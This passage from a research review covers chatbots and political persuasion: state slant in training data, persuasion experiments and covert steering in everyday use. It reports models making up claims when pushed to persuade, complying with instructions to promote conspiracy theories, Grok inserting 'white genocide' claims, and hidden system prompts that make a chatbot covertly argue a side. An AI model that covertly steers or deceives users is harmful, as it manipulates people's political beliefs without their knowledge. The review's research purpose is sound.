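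If models favour a government mainly because of their pretraining data, that government can gain influence over foreign models by publishing more text and letting others copy it. If post-training is the main cause, the developer decides whether the model favours a government and can correct any bias without rebuilding the training data.

### Thirty-seven countries

Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by studying countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their official language. In such countries, the local media probably supply much of a model's training text about local politics in that language. The researchers found 37 such countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway, and asked four models about 134 questions on each, in English and in the national language.

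The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models answered about equally favourably in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the local one. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about China or the United States, so answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom are not more favourable to every government.

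This evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from freer ones in wealth, the amount of text online and how openly people criticise their leaders in writing. Some of these differences result from state control, but others may not. The selection also leaves out countries that share a language with many others, so we can infer little from it about Saudi Arabia or Cuba. State media in those countries compete with text from other countries, so the government's influence on models may be weaker.

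Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintended, and they write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to affect models. Governments wrote this text to persuade human readers, and developers collected it because it was free and plentiful. State outlets seldom charge readers, while some independent newspapers have put up paywalls or sued AI companies for using their articles. The imbalance could therefore grow even if no government tries to exploit it.

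### Newer models

The models in the published study are now several generations old, so the researchers repeated their tests for a companion website, *Model Audit*. It covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Six models rather than one graded the answers, so the result depends less on any single grader's slant.

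DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap between the languages because its English answers about China were already strongly favourable. Its Chinese answer was more favourable in 59 percent of comparisons. Its English answers used the official slogan "whole-process people's democracy" for China's political system and described the legal system as fundamentally fair. Of the models compared, it was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

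This differs from what Lim and Röttger found for DeepSeek-V3, which criticised China in English about as often as an American model did. The later model may be more slanted in English, or direct political questions may reveal more slant than writing tasks do. If the change is real, it matters for influence abroad, because a slant that appears only in Chinese mostly affects people who write in Chinese.

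The new tests leave out questions that a model refused in either language, whereas the published study kept most of them. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the questions and Gemini refused 23.8 percent. *Cross-National Audit* repeats the study of 37 countries and again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free. In that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent. The results for these models therefore rest on different sets of questions.

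*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases from memory. But the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 64. The researchers searched the whole answer for the missing words, so longer answers had more chances of a match. These differences make the comparison between old and new models less reliable than the comparison among newer ones.

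### Political steering in the United States

In May 2025, Grok inserted claims of "white genocide" into unrelated conversations, the clearest case of deliberate steering outside an autocracy. Waight and colleagues report that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and updated the chatbot within days. The episode does not show that any user came to believe the claims.

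American conservatives had by then been accusing other developers of political bias for years. Lim and Röttger write that in 2023 users found ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to make images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Google said the system sometimes overcompensated in trying to show a diverse range of people.

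In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral and not distort answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas", such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

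In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and ask vendors for documents that describe the model and its acceptable uses. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The order gives the American government much less control than China's rules give Beijing. It covers what agencies buy, while China's rules determine which chatbots the public may use. An American developer can decline federal business and still sell to everyone else. Vendors can also meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts or evaluations. But the order's standards are broad, like China's, and a developer that wants federal contracts may apply them to the models it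 sells to all its customers, as Ball and Hackemann expect of firms that want access to a large market.

Buyl and colleagues object to neutrality rules in general. They argue that people with different politics disagree about what counts as neutral, so whoever enforces such a rule can use it against views they dislike. They would rather governments required firms to disclose the choices that affect a model's slant, and prevented one or a few companies from dominating the market. The order supports disclosure, as they recommend, but it uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma, which illustrates the danger they describe.

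The objection has limits, because some claims are false whatever one's politics, and a buyer can reasonably demand accurate answers. It applies most strongly to questions of value and emphasis, such as how much of an article on a president should cover that president's failures. It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any model's answers. Developers have replaced their models several times since July 2025, so an audit that found a political shift would still have to separate the order's effect from that of other changes in training.

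### From slanted answers to opinions

These audits measure only what models write, so they don't show whether readers' beliefs change. Some readers are unlikely to change their minds. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay on Xi Jinping's achievements may already know the official line and just need an acceptable essay. Other readers may come across the slant in an answer about history or business when they weren't looking for politics.

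The effect also depends on what people would otherwise read. A model's answer in Chinese can be more favourable to the government than its answer in English and still be more critical than a newspaper in Beijing. In Lim and Röttger's study, GPT-4o-mini still criticised China in 18 percent of its Chinese texts on Chinese issues. Such a model might weaken the government's influence on someone who sees only state media, but strengthen it on a Chinese speaker in a country with a free press. China blocks ChatGPT, so many of the people who use it in Chinese probably live in countries with a free press.

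Waight and colleagues worry that models make state media more persuasive by hiding its source. Readers can discount an article in the *People's Daily* because they know who publishes it, but they cannot do this when a chatbot repeats the same argument in its own words. This is plausible, since Croatian listeners who distrusted Serbian radio moved away from its message, but it is still a conjecture that people accept such arguments more readily from a chatbot. Researchers could test it by showing people the same slanted text, presented to some as an article from a named state newspaper and to others as a chatbot's answer, and then comparing their opinions.

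## How persuasive are chatbots when people agree to a political conversation?

Researchers measure how far a chatbot can change people's minds by telling it to argue for one side of a political question and paying people to discuss the question with it. Every participant receives the message, so these experiments measure what Zaller calls acceptance, but not reception.

### How far one conversation moves opinion

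*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which covered 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages about the issue with one model, then rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

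A written message can produce much of this effect without a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model added only 2.9 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find that interaction clearly improved on a generic message. A government could therefore get a good part of the effect from written posts, if people read them to the end.

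Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other during an election campaign. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results. The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people and took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved voters who opposed the promoted candidate by about ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation about legalising psychedelic drugs also had a double-digit effect in Massachusetts.

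As in the research on campaigns, the effect was smallest where most people had already made up their minds, in this case a presidential race between two very well-known candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American participants warmed to the other candidate but seldom changed how they planned to vote.

These voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning does not prevent the effect. Labels on political chatbots would therefore probably not protect people much.

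*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots changed the views of 13.6 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for an advertisement. That comparison is weaker because the researchers' own video failed to load, so they adapted the advertisement figure from an earlier experiment.

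A typical participant read about 600 words from the chatbot and typed 68 in reply, which must have taken several times as long as watching the video advertisement. Per minute, the advertisement may have been just as persuasive. For a government, the chatbot's advantage is that it can hold someone's attention for longer, if it can get that attention at all.

A second experiment tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

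### Training, instructions and personal data

In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues examined what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in pretraining computing power was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

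The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it scored highest. With two open-weight Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points. Training the models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

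The reply-picking method made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government could therefore manage without one of the largest models, but it would need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions it had measured before and after, and those are harder to get than the model.

Personal data made little difference. The researchers told some chatbots what the participant thought and why, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. On average, this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant gain from tailoring GPT-4's messages, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain either. These results are consistent, because detecting a gain of half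 a point takes a very large sample. So a government would hardly improve a chatbot's arguments by using its files on citizens, though the files might help it decide whom to approach.

Instructions mattered more. Each chatbot received one of eight strategies at random. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values.

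### AI against expert humans

People in an online survey might be easy for anyone to persuade. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants talked to either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

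The researchers recruited skilled persuaders to compete with the AI. The laypeople were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 contestants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, with further bonuses for doing well against the AI. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

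| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The estimate of AI's lead over the coached debaters uses only the second experiment, while the estimates of its other leads combine all three. For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of practice with the AI that had outperformed them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

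The AI's advantage came from speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The rules of the experiment probably added to this advantage. Participants could not paste text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A government's paid commenters have no such restrictions and could paste in prepared arguments, so the government might gain less from replacing them with AI than the table suggests. The conversations were also all in writing and between strangers. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might be more persuasive than the humans in the experiment.

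### The number of claims

Both studies suggest that AI persuades by making many factual claims, true or not. In the 19-model study, the strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the contest with expert humans, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage. Lin and colleagues likewise found that chatbots were much less persuasive when not allowed to use facts.

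None of this proves that the claims themselves persuade people. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave people more time to think of objections. A long list of arguments may persuade because it looks like a strong case, or because it contains the one argument that suits the reader. Chen, Kalla and Le add that a model forbidden to use facts may argue worse in other ways.

An instruction to use facts did not always make chatbots more persuasive. It reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3. When another model rated the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's views moved. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, was most strongly related. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to agree, so this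 could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The number of claims a chatbot makes is still the best-supported explanation for why AI is more persuasive than humans, but it explains less about why one chatbot is more persuasive than another.

### Promoting falsehoods

The settings that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 19-model study, 81 percent of claims were accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and get 30 percent of its claims wrong. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the election experiments, said that a chatbot starts making up claims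 when it runs out of accurate evidence.

On this account, the false claims are a by-product of getting chatbots to make more claims. One test supports this, since telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. The contest with expert humans suggests that readers hardly notice whether claims are accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

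A government may want people to believe a claim that is itself false, which is harder than slipping a few errors into a reasonable case. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Ordinary GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than those against them.

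Safeguards made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect when promoting the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory and argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, so a government could have used these three without removing their safeguards.

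The chatbot limited to accurate information still raised belief somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. State media often do the same, and fact-checkers can do little about it because no single statement is false.

Three other results are less encouraging for a government that wants to spread falsehoods. In the first experiment, after a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, the correction came immediately and told them that the AI had misled them, which a government would try not to reveal.

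Participants were also reluctant to pass the falsehoods on. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The posts changed a great deal when the chatbot argued against the theory, but very little when it argued in favor. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately consider plausible. Such caution would limit how far a falsehood spreads beyond the people who talked to the chatbot.

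Finally, people may learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them repeatedly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner steered them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. They chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 35 percent of the time when a human paid to mislead them did, though some would have chosen it without any help. Claude's influence declined over the course of the quiz, while the human partners' influence did not. But about half of Claude's advice was wrong. A chatbot that is reliable about recipes and homework and misleads people only about a few political subjects would give them far fewer chances to catch it.

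### How long the effects last

In the 19-model study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. The contest with expert humans had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

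An effect of two points after most of a year is unusual for a conversation of about 14 minutes. It also suggests that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But for most purposes a government could not rely on one conversation. The government would have to hold the conversation shortly before a vote, as campaigns do, or keep the conversations going. None of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, or whether people get tired of them.

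### Weakening and strengthening opinions

Chatbots seem to be better at making people doubt their views than at making them surer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to either weaken or strengthen the views of 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen one had no detectable effect. In the American election experiment, a chatbot that supported the participant's own candidate also had little effect.

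Part of the reason may be that people who firmly hold a view have little room to move up the scale. The conspiracy experiments show that AI can strengthen a belief when people start undecided. Even in those experiments, arguments against a theory produced very large changes more often than arguments for it. With the GPT-4o model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments in favour.

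This asymmetry favors a government that wants to make its opponents less certain, or to leave people abroad unsure whom to believe, because those aims only require weakening opinions. A government that wants to turn lukewarm citizens into enthusiasts would probably gain much less.

### Getting people to act

Participants can change their answer on a rating scale without having to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real British petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the welfare of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used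 newer models and other strategies.

The researchers found no correlation between how much a chatbot changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. But they could compare only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

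Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mostly from those who had. Chatbots may therefore be able to mobilise supporters even though they do little to strengthen their views. This could be more useful to a government with a loyal minority than a small shift in average opinion.

The final experiment in the contest with expert humans measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group that talked about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither had a detectable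 effect on donations. The canvassers also had to type, which was an unfamiliar way for them to work.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are easy and safe. These two studies don't show that a chatbot could get people to do something harder and riskier, such as joining a banned protest or informing on a neighbour. Neither study tested whether a chatbot can talk people out of acting, which may matter more to a government that fears protest.

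### What the experiments have in common

The researchers in the main experiments paid people to take part, which gave the chatbot an attentive audience. Participants may also have been interested, since those in the 19-model study could stop after two exchanges without losing pay but continued for seven on average. But they had signed up for a survey, and people who would never do so may react differently.

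The researchers also chose the subject of the conversation, or at least required it to be a political claim or cause, whereas ordinary users choose their own subjects. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open, assigned conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, with one experiment each in Canada and Poland. People in these countries can check a chatbot's claims against a free press and have little reason to suspect that it speaks for the government. People in an autocracy might know fewer counter-arguments and so be easier to persuade, or they might distrust any chatbot that the state allows. The American and Polish results differed greatly, so an effect found in one country may not carry over to another.

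Finally, participants heard only one side, as they might under a government with a monopoly but not in a contested campaign. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments were the closest thing to an opponent's reply, and they eliminated the entire effect within minutes.

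## How much can a chatbot persuade covertly in everyday use?

A government that controls a chatbot's developer could try to influence people who never agreed to a political conversation. It could have the developer secretly instruct the chatbot to argue for a policy whenever a user mentioned a related subject. But people mostly use chatbots for things other than politics, so the instruction might seldom apply. If the chatbot instead forced politics into unrelated conversations, users would notice, as they did when Grok did this.

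### The eight-week experiment

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform to test covert persuasion and ran it from June to October 2026. The platform worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and used the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that participants would get used to the chatbot and come to trust it.

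They then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, they added a confidential instruction to the system prompt to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. The chatbot was to raise UBI at most once per conversation, only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes, and to argue its side in one or two sentences. The other 1,738 participants used the same chatbot without this instruction. In the final survey, 632 of these 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

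The researchers chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy case. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to many everyday subjects.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month to every adult, the covert arguments would have moved the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95 percent confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign that it was growing.

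The models themselves could change people's opinions. In a separate experiment with people recruited through a survey site, one conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### How many people received the message

The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

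The figure is low because users did not often raise a suitable subject, and the chatbot used few of the openings it had. Each participant had about 18 conversations with an opening for UBI during the eight weeks, and the chatbot used 11 percent of them. A bolder instruction could have led it to use more, but could not have created many openings on other subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems and 4.5 percent for everyday questions about money and work.

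### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Figures for Claude's ordinary users are similarly low for most of the year. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* defines politics more narrowly and finds that political conversations made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May, roughly as much as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of these ended in advice or a recommendation, but nearly half ended in an explanation, which could also be slanted.

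These shares rise near a vote. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary election raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20 percent. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the November midterms, about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer service touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September figure. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slanted answer might influence them more than in a presidential race. The experiment by Velez and colleagues ended a month before the election, so it missed this peak.

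A small share of conversations can also involve a larger share of people. If each conversation had a 0.51 percent chance of concerning elections, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week would raise the subject at least once in eight weeks. The real proportion is probably lower, because the same people are likely to raise it repeatedly. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for election information, based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common uses. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics are mostly those who follow it closely, whose minds are the hardest to change.

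### What the message did to those who received it

Low reception explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than the 60 percent who met any mention of UBI, because some mentions did not take that side.) Dividing the effect of assignment by this share gives the effect of receipt:

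0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The calculation assumes that the instruction never prevented anyone from having such a conversation, which is easy to accept because fewer than one percent of the other participants had one. It also assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through these conversations, which is less certain because mentions of UBI that did not clearly take the assigned side may also have had some influence. If they moved people in the intended direction, 0.07 SD is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14 SD.

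About half the participants had a persuasive conversation, and the message was about a fifth as effective on them as an open conversation. So the message's weak influence on the people it reached reduced the effect more than its failure to reach the rest, although Velez and colleagues stress that persuasive conversations rarely occur in ordinary use. The calculation suggests that even if the chatbot had reached everybody, opinion would have moved by only about 0.07 SD.

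Brevity is a likely reason. People who received the argument got it in just under three conversations on average, and a typical one contained 54 words about UBI. A typical recipient therefore read about 150 words on the subject over eight weeks, as an aside to something else. The open conversation typically contained 212 words about UBI and took place minutes before the survey.

Another reason may be that the effect faded over time. Among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receipt was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. However, this group was not random, since membership depended on how people used the chatbot.

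The effect on opinion was no larger in the group that had more persuasive conversations. The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. Because the effects on opinion were so small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between these groups.

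### When politics is part of the task

Covert persuasion worked better when it concerned the topic of the conversation. In a pilot during the first weeks on the platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

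The researchers did not preregister this pilot, and they compared the slanted chatbot with a balanced one instead of with no conversation. Still, it suggests that secrecy is not what makes covert persuasion weak. The chatbot hid its purpose here too, but it could argue at length because the user had come to talk about the subject. Most of the effect came from people becoming less convinced that social media is harmful, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots are better at weakening views than strengthening them.

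Writing assistants can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text leaning one way. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave people political tasks, such as dividing up a public budget, and let them consult a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. The opinions and decisions of people who used a slanted model moved towards its slant, even when it opposed their own party.

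In all of these experiments, the researchers gave participants a task on the same subject as the slant, which ensured that they received the slanted text. Ordinary users sometimes choose such tasks themselves when they ask a chatbot to write political text for school or work. A student who asks for an essay on a government's economic policy receives several hundred words on it, far more than the asides about UBI contained. So a developer under state orders would probably gain more by slanting answers to political requests than by inserting politics elsewhere, although it would reach only the people who make such requests.

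### What users notice

At the end of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased and was trying to persuade them, even though the chatbot's instruction was restrained. They were also less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale and only just statistically significant.

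The covert group trusted the platform about as much as the other participants did, and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone who held at least ten conversations a week, so the number of messages is weak evidence of whether dissatisfied users would have left without payment. A developer with tens of millions of users it doesn't pay might lose some of them, and a government would then lose its access to them.

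Arguing more forcefully would increase this risk. Participants saw much more bias when the chatbot was told to argue openly (1.28 SD more than in an ordinary chat) than when it was told to argue covertly (0.12 SD more). The researchers also took 437 real messages that the chatbot had answered with a covert argument and generated new replies under the open instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of the pairs.

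Users who suspect a chatbot of bias are harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger version also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the share of participants who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34 to 22 percent.

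People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The chatbot's claims in this experiment were true, so an accusation of bias can make people resist accurate information as well as propaganda. A government could exploit this by accusing foreign chatbots of bias, whether or not they are biased.

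A more general warning had a larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political questions, this short warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue, in addition to the warning, did not detectably increase the protection. The warning did not significantly lower trust in AI generally.

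The election experiments had suggested that labels do little to reduce persuasion, but all the voters knew the AI's aim, so the experiments could not show how much more they would have been persuaded without a warning. A warning may therefore be worth having even if it leaves half the effect in place. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning immediately before an assigned political conversation and did not test whether people would remember it weeks later, when a chatbot slips an argument into mortgage advice.

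### The cost of persuading a voter

A government or campaign without a chatbot of its own would have to pay to bring people into conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of this from experiments in which chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. Both raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about five remained a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people and compared them with advertisements that YouTube viewers cannot skip:

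| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta's platforms paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid members of a survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A persuaded voter here means one additional supporter of the policy, who may not vote any differently. The cost per persuaded voter is the price of reaching one person divided by the share of people the message persuades. For the survey site, that is $2.39 / 0.05, or about $48.

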